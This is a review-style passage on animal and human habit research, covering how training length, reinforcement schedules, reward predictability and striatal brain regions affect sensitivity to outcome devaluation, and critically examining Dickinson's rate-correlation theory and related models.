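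The ranking also changes if training is measured by rewards earned. Adams's 1980 rats, on their interval schedule, could earn at most about 30 pellets per half-hour session, or 120 over the four sessions. Even with the pellets from their first session, they probably earned far fewer than the 360 per lever that counted as long training in the 1998 omission experiment. Yet they were already insensitive, while Bouton's rats were still sensitive after about 1,054 rewards.

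No fixed number of sessions, presses or rewards therefore marks the point at which a rat acquires a habit, and the reinforcement schedule also matters. A paper that reports only "extended training" leaves out information readers need to compare it with other studies.

### How reliable the effect is

Longer training can make rats and mice insensitive to devaluation, and laboratories in several countries have found this using both illness and fullness. But it doesn't do so reliably, and nobody has shown that it eventually happens on every schedule. Despite these limits, researchers often describe the shift to habit as settled. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, for example, opens by stating that responses an animal repeats in a consistent context gradually become habitual.

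Some of the apparent support is also indirect. Many studies of the brain train all their animals for a long time on an interval schedule and confirm that the healthy ones are insensitive. Without a short-trained group, these studies can't show that the length of training was responsible. The rats in the 1980 study were insensitive after just five sessions, so the schedule alone might explain the insensitivity in the brain studies.

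The groups are usually small. Balleine and colleagues compared groups of eight rats in their work on action sequences, and Bar Or and Klavir had eight long-trained mice. When two groups of eight differ by one standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a large effect, a conventional test detects the difference slightly less than half the time. Small groups can therefore make goal-directed animals look habitual. The studies of head-fixed mice and of mice with two levers are more convincing than most, because each animal was its own control and the experimenters tested whether training length changed the effect of devaluation.

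No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the rodent experiments by length of training. The average size of the effect is therefore unknown, as is the number of unpublished experiments in which overtrained animals stayed goal-directed. A large repeat of Adams's comparison between 100 and 500 pellets would be a good first step, especially if it gave both groups the same number of sessions.

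## Ratio schedules, interval schedules and the rate-correlation theory

A rat on a ratio schedule gets more food by pressing faster, while a rat on an interval schedule mostly does not. In 1985 Anthony Dickinson proposed that this is why interval schedules produce habits so readily. He thought the same idea could explain why overtraining produces habits, because a rat with long practice presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any link between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. Tests of the theory have had mixed results.

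### What faster pressing earns

On a random ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of earning a pellet. If that chance is 1 in n, a rat that presses r times a minute earns, on average,

reward rate = r / n

On a random interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable time that averages T, and then waits for the rat's next press. If the rat presses at random moments, that wait averages 1/r. The time from one pellet to the next is therefore T + 1/r on average, which gives

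reward rate = 1 / (T + 1/r)

Psychologists call these formulas feedback functions. The table compares a ratio of 20 with an interval of 60 seconds.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio of 20 | Pellets per minute, 60-second interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

Going from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles the food a rat earns on the ratio schedule but adds less than 3 per cent on the interval schedule, where only a very slow rat gains much by speeding up. Researchers still argue about the exact shape of the curve relating food rate to press rate on interval schedules, but they agree that it flattens.

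Interval schedules also differ from ratio schedules in rewarding pauses. On an interval schedule, a pellet may become available while the rat is doing something else, so the longer the rat has waited, the more likely its next press is to earn one. After a pause of τ seconds, the chance is 1 − e^(−τ/T). With T at 60 seconds, that is about 5 per cent after 3 seconds and 39 per cent after 30. On a ratio schedule of 20, it is always 5 per cent. This difference alone could make animals press more slowly on interval schedules, whatever they know about the lever.

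### The matched schedules of 1983

Rats on ratio and interval schedules usually differ in how many pellets they get per press and per minute, and either difference might affect whether a habit forms. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) controlled for each difference by yoking, in which one animal's results set the schedule for another. In one comparison, each rat on an interval schedule had a partner on a ratio schedule whose presses were equally likely to produce a pellet. In the other, each rat on a ratio schedule had a partner on an interval schedule that could earn pellets at the same rate.

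In both comparisons, devaluing the pellets with illness reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats.

In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) use the second comparison to argue against theories in which an animal learns the effect of a press from the probability that it is rewarded. The interval rats pressed more slowly for the same number of pellets, so each of their presses was more likely to produce one. Under those theories, the interval rats should have been the more goal-directed group.

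Other laboratories have since found the same difference. In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, mice trained for 14 days, ending on either a ratio schedule of 20 or an interval schedule of 60 seconds. Only the mice on the ratio schedule were sensitive to devaluation.

### Why steady pressing hides the connection

Dickinson's theory builds on William Baum's 1973 proposal. Baum divided a session into short windows, counted the responses and rewards in each, and calculated the correlation between the two counts. Dickinson suggested that an animal's knowledge that its action produces the outcome depends on the correlation it has experienced.

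Suppose a rat new to a ratio schedule makes 2, 12, 4 and 14 presses in four successive time windows and earns 0, 1, 0 and 1 pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is 0.98. Weeks later it makes 10, 11, 10 and 11 presses and earns 1, 0, 0 and 1 pellets, and the correlation is zero. The schedule is the same, but the rat's pressing now varies too little for the correlation to reflect it.

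For a random ratio schedule, the expected correlation follows from treating each press as an independent 1-in-n chance:

correlation = s / √(s² + m(n − 1))

Here m is the average number of presses in a window and s is their standard deviation. With a ratio of 20 and an m of 10, the correlation is 0.34 if s is 5 and 0.07 if s is 1. The correlation falls as pressing gets steadier or faster, or as the ratio gets larger. Practice usually makes rats both faster and steadier.

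On an interval schedule, the correlation between press rate and pellet rate is low almost from the start because extra presses earn so little. Some correlation remains while the rat still takes long breaks, since a window with no presses also has no pellets. Once the breaks stop, the rat has no correlation left to detect. On this theory, the schedule and the amount of training matter only through their effect on the correlation.

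### The Perez and Dickinson model

A low correlation explains why goal-directed control fades, but not why the rat keeps pressing. To explain the pressing, Dickinson kept the old idea that rewards strengthen a stimulus-response association. Perez and Dickinson combined the two ideas in equations and published the final version as *A theory of actions and habits* (2020).

In their simulations, an animal remembers its last 20 windows of 20 seconds each, a little under seven minutes in all. Whenever a window ends, its counts of presses and pellets enter memory and the oldest window drops out. The animal then calculates the correlation, c, and updates its goal-directed strength, g:

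new g = θc + (1 − θ)c̄

The term c̄ is the average of the correlations so far, and θ, set to 0.5 in the main simulations, is the weight on the latest correlation. If the memory contains no presses or no pellets, the correlation is undefined and g does not change.

Habit strength, h, changes with each press:

- after a press that earns a pellet, h rises by α₊ × [1 − (g + h)]
- after a press that earns nothing, h falls by α₋ × (g + h)

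The terms multiplied by α₊ and α₋ are prediction errors, the differences between what happened and what the animal expected. If g is 0.4 and h is 0.2, a pellet raises h by α₊ × 0.4 and its absence lowers h by α₋ × 0.6. Perez and Dickinson make α₊ larger than α₋ because most presses produce no pellet and a habit could otherwise hardly grow.

The two strengths then add up to give the probability of a press in each second:

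p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(I × g + h − C)))

I is 1 when the animal wants the food and 0 when devaluation is complete, so complete devaluation removes the contribution of g and leaves h unchanged. C is the total strength at which the animal presses half the time, and τ, which here no longer means a pause, sets how sharply pressing changes around that point.

Perez and Dickinson chose to add the goal-directed and habit strengths because, in the 1983 results, the ratio rats pressed about as much as the interval rats after devaluation. Both groups' presses had been equally likely to be rewarded, so their habit strengths should have been the same. The pressing that remained in the ratio rats would then be habitual, and the pressing they lost would have been goal-directed. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the absence of a difference between the two groups.

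The equations have a consequence that helps explain why nobody can see a habit forming during ordinary training. If each press pays with probability q, habit strength settles when its gains and losses balance, at

g + h = qα₊ / (qα₊ + (1 − q)α₋)

The right-hand side doesn't contain g, so when steadier pressing lowers g, h grows to compensate. The rat presses at about the same rate, but h now accounts for more of the pressing.

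### What the simulations reproduce

Perez and Dickinson simulated the 1983 experiment with 200 runs on a 15-second interval schedule, each matched to a run on a ratio schedule with the same probability of reward. By the third session, g was about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and close to zero on the interval schedule. Over ten sessions, h grew and g declined, so the simulated ratio animals also became less sensitive to devaluation.

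The goal-directed part alone reproduces several familiar results. Simulated animals press less when the ratio is larger, the interval is longer or the food is delayed. With 20-second windows, a delay of 32 seconds puts every pellet in a different window from the press that earned it, which hides the connection. In an experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), delaying food by 20 seconds abolished rats' sensitivity to devaluation. The simulated animals also press less when free food is the same as the food they earn than when it is different, as real rats do in contingency degradation. They stay goal-directed when they alternate between two levers with different rewards, because each switch restores the missing variation.

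During extinction, once there are no pellets in memory, the animal can't calculate a correlation, so g stops changing however long the lever earns nothing. Pressing stops only because h becomes negative and cancels g. Robert Rescorla had found something similar in 1993. He extinguished one of two responses, restored it with a new food and then devalued one of the original foods. Rats cut back on the extinguished response about as much as on the one he had not extinguished, so they still knew what it had earned.

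The model fails to explain why animals keep pressing faster on ratio schedules than on matched interval schedules. It predicts that rats will end up pressing equally fast on both, because total strength settles at a level set by q. Perez and Dickinson attribute the faster pressing on ratio schedules to the fact that interval schedules reward pausing, an effect their habit equation leaves out.

A more serious problem comes from the experiments that made overtraining famous. When every press earns a pellet, n is 1, and the formula for the correlation gives exactly 1 as long as pressing varies at all. With g at 1, a pellet is never better than expected, so h cannot grow. The model therefore predicts that no amount of training on this schedule will produce a habit. Garr and colleagues' overtrained rats fit that prediction, but Adams's rats do not, since they were insensitive to devaluation after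 earning 500 pellets at one per press. Perez and Dickinson nonetheless count Adams's result among the evidence for their account.

The theory also has trouble explaining why free pellets made Adams's rats insensitive, because with the lever withdrawn there were no presses from which to update either g or h. Perez and Dickinson suggest multiplying h by a drive term, D, which grows when the chamber itself excites the animal. Free pellets might raise D and so increase the habit's influence, but the simulations don't include this.

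Yamada and Toda (2023), in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, report that a single model reproduces the effects of training length, schedule and choice without assuming that the rat calculates correlations. The model treats behaviour as a network in which an animal moves between responses such as pressing, sniffing and grooming. The animal chooses a response by its current value and takes the shortest route to it. After enough reward, so many routes pass through lever pressing that the animal presses on its way to other responses, even when the food is worthless to it.

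### Measuring the correlation

The correlation that simulated rats experience depends on how they press, so it matters what correlation real rats experience. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) calculated that correlation for 36 rats in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, using a limited memory like the model's.

They compared ratio schedules with an interval schedule that doesn't reward pausing. On this regulated-probability schedule, a computer uses the time the rat took to make its last 50 presses to set the chance that the next one earns a pellet. Suppose the target is a pellet a minute. If the 50 presses took 150 seconds, the next press has a 5 per cent chance of earning a pellet, and if they took 300 seconds, 10 per cent. The rat earns a pellet a minute on average either way, and one long pause has little effect on the chance of reward.

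For the first ten sessions, some rats pressed on a ratio-20 schedule, while their partners on the regulated schedule could earn pellets at the same rate. Both groups experienced positive rate correlations, which didn't differ detectably between the groups early or late in this phase. By the end of another ten sessions, the correlations were near zero in both groups and in a third group that had moved to an ordinary interval schedule.

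Dickinson's explanation of overtraining predicts this decline, but the similarity between schedules is a problem for his explanation of the ratio-interval difference. The formula above suggests that luck dominates on a ratio of 20, so a rat learns little from small changes in its own speed. Early in training, rats on a ratio of 10 experienced higher correlations than rats on a ratio of 20, so the theory might work better for lower ratios. But Pérez and colleagues didn't devalue the food, so nobody knows whether the rats with higher correlations were more goal-directed.

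The rats pressed about equally fast on the ratio and regulated schedules, and more slowly on the ordinary interval schedule. This would be expected if the usual difference in speed is caused by the reward for pausing rather than by the correlation. In an earlier experiment, however, rats pulling a chain responded faster on the ratio schedule than on the regulated one.

### Whether people track it

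Unlike rats, people can say what they think a response does. Phil Reed reported in 2001 that people judged a key press to be more effective on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when each press was equally likely to produce the outcome.

In *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*, Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016) also removed the reward for pausing. Cambridge students inserted coins into on-screen dispensers to win sweets. Some machines ran on ratio schedules and others on regulated-probability schedules. In the critical comparison, each coin had an 8 per cent chance of winning a sweet on either machine. The 36 students in the analysis responded equally fast on both during training, but when they could choose, they put more coins into the ratio machine (p = 0.02). Neither the probability of reward nor the timing of responses explains that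 preference, but a difference in the correlation between response rate and reward rate could. This is one modest result, though, and the training data showed no such difference between the machines.

Tracking a correlation over several minutes may also take more attention than the theory suggests. Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, had some participants count backwards in sevens while they pressed a key. Much like laboratory animals, they pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules that gave reinforcement at the same rate. Participants who were free to concentrate tended to follow the feedback function whatever the schedule.

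In one of Reed's experiments, participants lost a point for each press and gained 60 for each reward. The average net gain per press was therefore 5 points on a ratio of 10, 1 point on a ratio of 30 and nothing on a ratio of 60. Participants who weren't counting pressed less as the ratio grew, which was sensible, but those who were counting pressed most on the ratio of 30.

So people can probably learn how their effort affects their rewards, but they seem to behave most like rats when they are too busy to learn this. The human results therefore support Dickinson's account of rats less strongly than they first appear to. These experiments also didn't change the value of the reward, so they can't show whether anyone was responding out of habit.

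### Fixed and random intervals

Interval schedules can be predictable. On a fixed interval schedule, food becomes available after the same delay each time, and animals learn to wait after each reward and then respond faster as the next one approaches. DeRusso and colleagues (2010) gave animals extended training on fixed or random intervals. Those on random intervals became insensitive to devaluation, while those on fixed intervals stayed sensitive.

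Fixed-interval and variable-interval schedules have similar overall feedback functions, since pressing faster earns little extra on either. But Perez and Dickinson point out that uneven pressing on a fixed interval keeps the animal's experienced correlation between presses and pellets high. Time windows just after a pellet contain few presses and those just before the next contain many, so presses and pellets rise and fall together however long training lasts. The animal would be misreading the schedule slightly, because pressing faster doesn't bring the food sooner.

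DeRusso and colleagues emphasised uncertainty about when food would become available. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* notes that an animal on a random interval averaging 60 seconds can hardly predict when a press will produce food, yet its pressing can become habitual. If it knew when to expect food, it might keep the food in mind and keep acting to get it. Contiguity, the closeness in time of a press and a pellet, is another possible explanation. Animals on a fixed interval make more of their presses in the seconds before food arrives than animals on a random interval do.

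The experiment shows that interval schedules don't inevitably produce habits. Fixed intervals improve the correlation, the predictability and the contiguity together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three protects against habits.

### Rich and lean intervals

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2020) varied the length of random intervals instead. After moderate training, their rats were sensitive to devaluation on a 15-second schedule but not on a 45-second one. With prolonged training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too. Garr and colleagues concluded that goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the correlation between actions and outcomes. They proposed that rats learn what the lever does from pellets that closely follow presses. They reasoned that learning takes longer on the 45-second schedule because this happens less often.

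The early difference is a weak objection to Dickinson's theory. At 20 presses a minute, a rat earns about 3.33 pellets a minute on the 15-second schedule, and pressing twice as fast raises this to 3.64. On the 45-second schedule, the same change raises earnings only from 1.25 to 1.29 pellets a minute. The richer schedule has both the stronger link between pressing and food and the better contiguity, so both theories predict more goal-directed control on that schedule.

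The later change is much harder to explain with Dickinson's theory. More training should have made the rats respond more steadily and weakened the correlation between response rate and reward rate, yet their behavior became goal-directed. Their earlier insensitivity was probably due to slow learning about the lever rather than habit.

The 2025 experiments in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* seem at first to contradict Garr and colleagues. Rats had two levers, available one at a time, and in the first two experiments each lever earned a different food. All the groups in the table had 15 sessions before the illness treatment devalued one of the foods.

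| Experiment | Average interval for both levers | Total rewards | Pressed less for the devalued food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |

Only the rats that earned many rewards at a high rate were insensitive to devaluation. The number of days can't explain this, since every group had the same number of sessions. The schedule alone can't explain it either, because rats on the 15-second schedule with fewer rewards still pressed less for the devalued food. However, the difference between the two groups in the first experiment was uncertain, because the test of whether devaluation affected them differently gave p = 0.09, with 12 rats in each group.

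In a third experiment, both levers earned the same food, one on a 15-second schedule and the other on a 90-second schedule. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers, with a larger reduction on the 15-second lever. Yet rats averse to the food also kept pressing that lever more than the other, relative to their earlier rates. The researchers suggest that frequent reward strengthens both goal-directed control and habit. If the two add together, as in the Perez and Dickinson model, the same lever can show both a larger drop and more remaining pressing.

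They reconcile their results with those of Garr and colleagues by proposing that goal-directed control on a lean schedule first grows, as the rat slowly learns that pressing earns rewards, and later fades as its pressing becomes steady. Their lean-schedule rats had earned enough rewards to get past the early stage. This could be right, but a theory in which sensitivity may rise and then fall can fit almost any single test result, unless it also predicts when the fall will begin.

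The second experiment raises a separate difficulty for the model. Rats on the 90-second schedule stayed with one lever for about 24 minutes at a time. Perez and Dickinson explain lasting goal-directed control with two levers by the switches between them, but a memory of less than seven minutes would contain no switch for most of that period, yet the rats remained goal-directed. The researchers conclude that the memory would have to be longer, or able to combine separate episodes. A longer memory is easy to add to the equations, but it makes the model somewhat less simple.

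### Matching the work in mice

Many laboratories now train mice on standard schedules without yoking them, and then attribute any difference to the schedule. But presses per reward and the rate of reward can also differ, as Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*. Mice on a 60-second interval schedule made about 5 presses per drop of sucrose, while mice on a nominal ratio of 20 made about 25. The interval mice also earned more than five times as many drops per minute.

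Chevée and colleagues then designed ratio schedules to match the number of presses per reward made by mice on interval schedules, under three levels of food restriction. Hungrier mice pressed faster, and this effect was larger on ratio schedules, where pressing faster earned more food. After seven days on these schedules, 41 food-restricted mice took two devaluation tests on consecutive days, one after an hour of free access to sucrose and the other after an hour of free access to chow.

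Neither the schedule (p = 0.28) nor the level of food restriction had a detectable effect on sensitivity to devaluation. The order of the tests had a large effect. Mice pressed less on the second day whichever food they had just eaten, presumably because they had learned on the first day that the lever no longer worked.

This is weak evidence against Dickinson. After a week on a low ratio, the ratio mice didn't appear goal-directed either, so their results show little about whether interval schedules weaken goal-directed control. Under strong food restriction, they averaged 9.2 presses a minute after chow and 10.8 after sucrose, although devaluation should have made them press less after sucrose. In a preference test with sixteen of the mice, an hour of either food did make them prefer the other. But chow was also their daily diet, and Chevée and colleagues can't rule out that filling up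 on it affected the mice's motivation differently from filling up on sucrose.

The training data are more useful to the theory. Mice on interval schedules spaced their presses more evenly than mice on the matched ratio schedules, and hungrier mice pressed more evenly on both. Such steady pressing should hide the link between effort and food, although Chevée and colleagues measured the gaps between presses, not the correlation itself.

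## Choice, predictable reward and attention

Rats trained with two levers often stay goal-directed, perhaps because switching between them keeps their pressing from becoming steady. But rats with a single lever can also stay goal-directed through very long training if the signal to press only sometimes leads to food.

### Two actions and two foods

Colwill and Rescorla's rats typically had two actions that earned different foods. That may be why they stayed goal-directed despite long practice in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985), and became more goal-directed in *The role of response-reinforcer associations increases throughout extended instrumental training* (1988). In a later experiment that Turner and Balleine describe, each action earned one food during one signal and the other food during a second signal. After devaluation,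 the rats used the signal to choose the action that would earn the food they still liked.

In an early explanation, Adams suggested that a rat working repeatedly for the same food gradually stops representing its taste and remembers only that it is good. Illness puts a rat off a particular taste, so it would have little effect on pressing that no longer depended on the taste. A rat earning two foods would have a reason to keep telling them apart. Holland made a similar proposal in 2004, and found that rats still formed habits when they had two actions that earned the same food.

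In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson tested this explanation by giving all their rats two foods. One group had two levers available at once, and pressing each lever earned a different food on a random interval averaging 60 seconds. The other group had one lever, which they pressed for one of the foods, and received the second food whether or not they pressed. Both groups trained extensively and got similar amounts of each food. Only the rats with one lever became insensitive to devaluation, so tasting two foods isn't enough to prevent a habit.

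Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) ran a similar comparison with 42 children aged three and four. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play cartoon clips, with one butterfly for each of two cartoons. Half the children saw both butterflies and could choose, while the other half saw one at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times in a row. Next, they gave every child a minute with both butterflies, but touching them no longer played clips. The children who had been able to choose mostly touched the butterfly for the other cartoon, while those who had seen one butterfly at a time touched both about equally.

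This experiment addresses a gap in the rat study, because both groups of children earned both outcomes by their own actions. But it is not a study of overtraining. Training lasted about six minutes and nobody tested the children earlier, so those who saw one butterfly at a time may never have learned which butterfly played which cartoon.

### What the second action adds

An animal can learn that an action causes an outcome only if it knows what happens when it doesn't act. A rat that presses constantly stops getting this information. *Training Effects*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson's explanation that people and animals in this position "no longer experience the full causal contingency". They miss the episodes in which they do nothing and get nothing. When two levers earn different foods, a rat pressing the left one also learns that the right one's food doesn't come by itself.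 This applies the rate-correlation idea to choice. It can also explain Holland's result, because when both levers earn the same food, that food keeps arriving while the rat ignores one of them.

Rats don't seem to need a free choice between actions to stay goal-directed. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) point out in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* that only one of the two-action experiments they reviewed offered both actions at once. In the others, each action had its own training and test sessions. The rats in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* had no choice of lever either, and most groups stayed goal-directed.

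A second action might also work by weakening the habit rather than by preserving knowledge. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a 500-agent simulation of Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment. The two responses competed, so the agents practised neither enough to form a strong habit, and their current preferences could still determine which they chose. The devaluation test can't distinguish these explanations, because a rat would remain sensitive to devaluation under either one.

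In some experiments, rats have also formed habits despite having a choice of rewards. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats could press one lever for saccharin or another for cocaine. When neither lever delivered a reward, they pressed the saccharin lever more, even after the experimenters had let them drink their fill of saccharin or had paired it with illness. The use of a drug may matter, but habits have also appeared with two ordinary rewards when a signal indicated which response would be rewarded, as in Bar Or and Klavir's work with mice.

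### Signals that always lead to food

Many everyday habits have an obvious trigger, unlike pressing a lever that is always available. Yet the rats in Bouton's laboratory that pressed for food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018) then investigated why in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*.

They first lengthened the tone to eight minutes, keeping the same random interval averaging 30 seconds between rewards. This time extended training did produce a habit. The longer tone was more like an ordinary session, but it also guaranteed that the rat would earn food, whereas about half of the 30-second tones had ended before the rat earned any.

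To separate the two differences, Thrailkill and colleagues used the 30-second tone again. One group could earn at least one pellet during every tone and the other during only half of the tones, but both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. After devaluation, the first group kept pressing and the second pressed less.

This result is hard to explain with the rate-correlation theory. Both groups pressed during the tone and very little outside it, so in both groups food came in the same periods as pressing. If anything, the correlation between pressing and food was stronger in the rats that formed the habit, because they never pressed through a whole tone without getting food.

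A 2021 follow-up used a six-second tone and much more frequent rewards. Rewarding only half the tones could change the spacing of the tones or of the rewards, so the researchers ran the comparison twice, once with the tone spacing held constant and once with the reward spacing held constant. Bouton reports the results of the two versions together, and they match the earlier ones.

| Signal to press | Signals that brought food | Result after extended training |
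|---|---|---|
| 30-second tone | Half | Goal-directed |
| 30-second tone | All | Habit |
| 8-minute tone | All | Habit |
| 6-second tone | Half | Goal-directed |
| 6-second tone | All | Habit |
| Insertion of the lever | All | Habit |
| Insertion of the lever | Half | Habit |

### When the lever is the signal

The last row of the table is the exception. It comes from *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017), which developed a method to give rats an unmistakable cue. A motor pushed the lever into the chamber, and the fifth press delivered a reward and withdrew the lever for a minute. Rats working for sucrose solution were sensitive to devaluation after one session with this method but not after six. Rats that also earned sucrose with every fifth press, but whose lever was always present, were still sensitive after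 43 sessions.

The rats' movements also fit the idea of a habit. Rats that had the lever as a cue started sooner, pressed faster and more evenly, and soon stopped checking the food tray before the fifth press, while the other rats kept checking.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because the one-minute wait also limited how much a fast rat could earn. The results with grain pellets were also less clear. Rats pressed less after filling up on pellets, even after 43 sessions, but in later experiments neither illness nor free rewards between trials reduced their pressing. Vandaele and colleagues suspect that the pellets were more filling than the sucrose used for comparison, which would make a habitual rat look goal-directed.

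Bouton's group repeated the procedure and found that when every signal led to food, rats cued by either a tone or the lever were goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after more. When only half the signals led to food, rats cued by the lever still formed a habit, and they pressed about as fast as rats that always got food. Bouton suggests that the lever's arrival is so noticeable that it remains a strong predictor of food even when food often doesn't follow, but he admits that he doesn't fully understand the difference.

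### Bouton's attention account

Bouton explains the results with tones by borrowing a rule that John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 for how animals learn about signals. Under this rule, an animal attends to a signal to the extent that what followed it last time was a surprise. In its simplest form,

attention on this trial = |reward on the last trial − reward expected on that trial|

If food counts as 1 and follows every tone, the expected reward rises from 0 towards 1 and attention falls towards 0. If food follows only half the tones, the expected reward stays around 0.5, so each trial turns out about 0.5 better or worse than expected and attention never fades. Experiments support this part of the account. Rats keep turning towards a light that brings food half the time, but lose interest in one that always does.

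Bouton's own proposal is that attention to the response declines along with attention to the signal. On this account, while a rat attends to its pressing, it recalls the food that pressing brings, so the food's current value can affect what it does. Once it stops attending, it presses when the tone comes on without thinking of the food, and devaluing the food makes no difference. Long training would produce habits because it usually makes rewards predictable, so a rat whose reward stayed uncertain could practise for months without forming a habit.

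The weakness of these experiments is that they varied how predictable the reward was without measuring attention to the response. The same data also fit Nicholas Mackintosh's rival theory, which is based on nearly the opposite assumption about signals. In his theory, animals attend more to the best predictor of a reward and ignore the others. A tone that is always followed by food would then draw attention away from pressing, while an unreliable tone would not.

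The two rules make different predictions about ratio schedules, where pressing is a good predictor of food. The Pearce-Hall rule implies that attention to pressing should fade and a habit should form, but ratio-trained pressing tends to stay goal-directed. Mackintosh's rule implies that the rat should keep attending to pressing. Bouton accepts that both rules may operate, but an account that can use either needs to specify in advance which one will apply.

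He rejects the simpler idea that animals stop thinking about the reward once it no longer surprises them. If they did, overtraining should also make them insensitive to changes in the reward's value when they merely respond to a signal for food and don't have to act to earn it, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't.

Another laboratory tried to change the demand on attention more directly. In *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, 36 rats worked on a 60-second fixed-interval schedule, which requires rats to keep track of time and normally keeps them goal-directed. After two weeks, a third of them began to hear a tone at the end of each interval, another third heard tones unrelated to their own rewards, and the rest heard none. Two weeks later, devaluation still reduced pressing in the other two groups but had no significant effect on the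 rats whose tone marked the end of the interval (p = 0.11).

That would make sense if the tone meant the rats no longer had to attend to time. But the evidence is thin, because the analysis included only ten rats and the change in the useful-tone group's sensitivity between the two tests fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The tone also gave the rats a clear trigger for pressing, which might have helped a habit form regardless of any change in attention.

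### Two habits in the same rat

A signal that triggers a habit should trigger a particular response, not just make the rat more active. As this predicts, Turner and Balleine's rats pressed whichever of their two levers matched the signal, even after devaluation. General excitement about food can't explain this, because it would have raised pressing on both levers.

Turner and Balleine's rats had only six sessions with the signals, each of which lasted two minutes and normally brought several pellets. Thrailkill and colleagues' rats had eleven times as many sessions with their unreliable tone and formed no habit. During the extinction test, Turner and Balleine's rats slowed down within each signal but started again when the next one came on, and their responding did not decline further after the first few minutes of the session. That might be another sign of habit, although the study had no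 goal-directed group for comparison.

In a second experiment, 23 rats had the same training, except that in the last three sessions one of the two signals brought food on only half its presentations. Devaluation then reduced pressing on the matching lever during the unreliable signal (p = 0.01) but had no significant effect during the reliable one. A rat can apparently press one lever for the food and another out of habit within the same session. However, Turner and Balleine tested the effect separately for each signal and don't report whether the two effects differed. They capped the pellets available during the reliable signal to limit the difference in food between the signals, but they didn't match the signals exactly, whereas Thrailkill and colleagues had matched their groups.

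### What makes a setting stable

Repeating an action in a stable setting, which researchers often say forms habits, is not enough if "stable" means only that the surroundings stay the same. Thrailkill and colleagues' rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions with the same lever and tone, as were Kosaki and Dickinson's two-lever rats after long training under unchanging conditions. Surroundings do affect whether an established habit appears, since a surprise or a move to a new chamber can bring back goal-directed control.

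A habit is more likely to form when only one action is available, but rats can form habits with two levers when a signal shows which one to press. Without such signals, a second lever may make habits less likely mostly because it keeps interrupting the rat's pressing of the first.

Predictable reward has the best support of the three, but its effect seems to depend on what predicts the reward. Vandaele and colleagues' rats with a permanent lever got sucrose for every fifth press, and Garr and colleagues' overtrained rats got food for every press. Both groups stayed goal-directed even though their rewards were fully predictable. In each case, the rat's own pressing was the best guide to when food would come. Habits seem to form more easily when a cue, or the chamber itself, predicts food so well that the rat gains little by tracking what its presses do. This would also explain why random intervals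 produce habits although the moment of reward is unpredictable. The rat can't tell which press will bring food, but it can expect food in the chamber if it keeps pressing.

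## Brain circuits and the recovery of goal-directed control

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have lost the knowledge that pressing brings that food, or it may still have the knowledge but not use it. The devaluation test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rat keeps pressing in both cases. Researchers have made rats with established habits sensitive to devaluation again, without letting them relearn what the lever does, by switching off a small brain region, surprising the rats, or moving them to another chamber. This should be impossible if overtraining erased the knowledge.

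### Two parts of the striatum

Much of the brain research concerns the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps control movement and learning. In rats, its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, receives input mainly from cortical areas that deal with touch and movement. The inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, receives input from prefrontal and parietal areas that combine several kinds of information.

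Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged either the dorsomedial or the dorsolateral striatum of rats before any training. The rats then pressed a lever for sucrose on interval schedules for long enough, according to Nelson, to make healthy rats insensitive to devaluation. After the experimenters paired the sucrose with illness, the control rats and the rats with dorsomedial damage kept pressing in the extinction test. The rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less, so the same training had not given them a habit.

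In 2005 Yin and colleagues found the reverse for damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, which made rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation, whether the operation came before or after training. Rats operated on after training had learned to press with an intact brain, so the damage must either have removed what they knew about the food or stopped them from using it.

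Goal-directed actions and habits depend on different parts of the striatum. But permanent damage before training reveals little about whether habits erase goal-directed control, because a rat without a working dorsolateral striatum may never form a habit. A better method is to let the habit form and then silence the region temporarily. Yin and colleagues did this in 2006, after ten days of training, and the rats adjusted better to an omission schedule than rats with a working dorsolateral striatum. Rats can learn during an omission schedule, however, so they may have been learning something new rather than using what they already knew.

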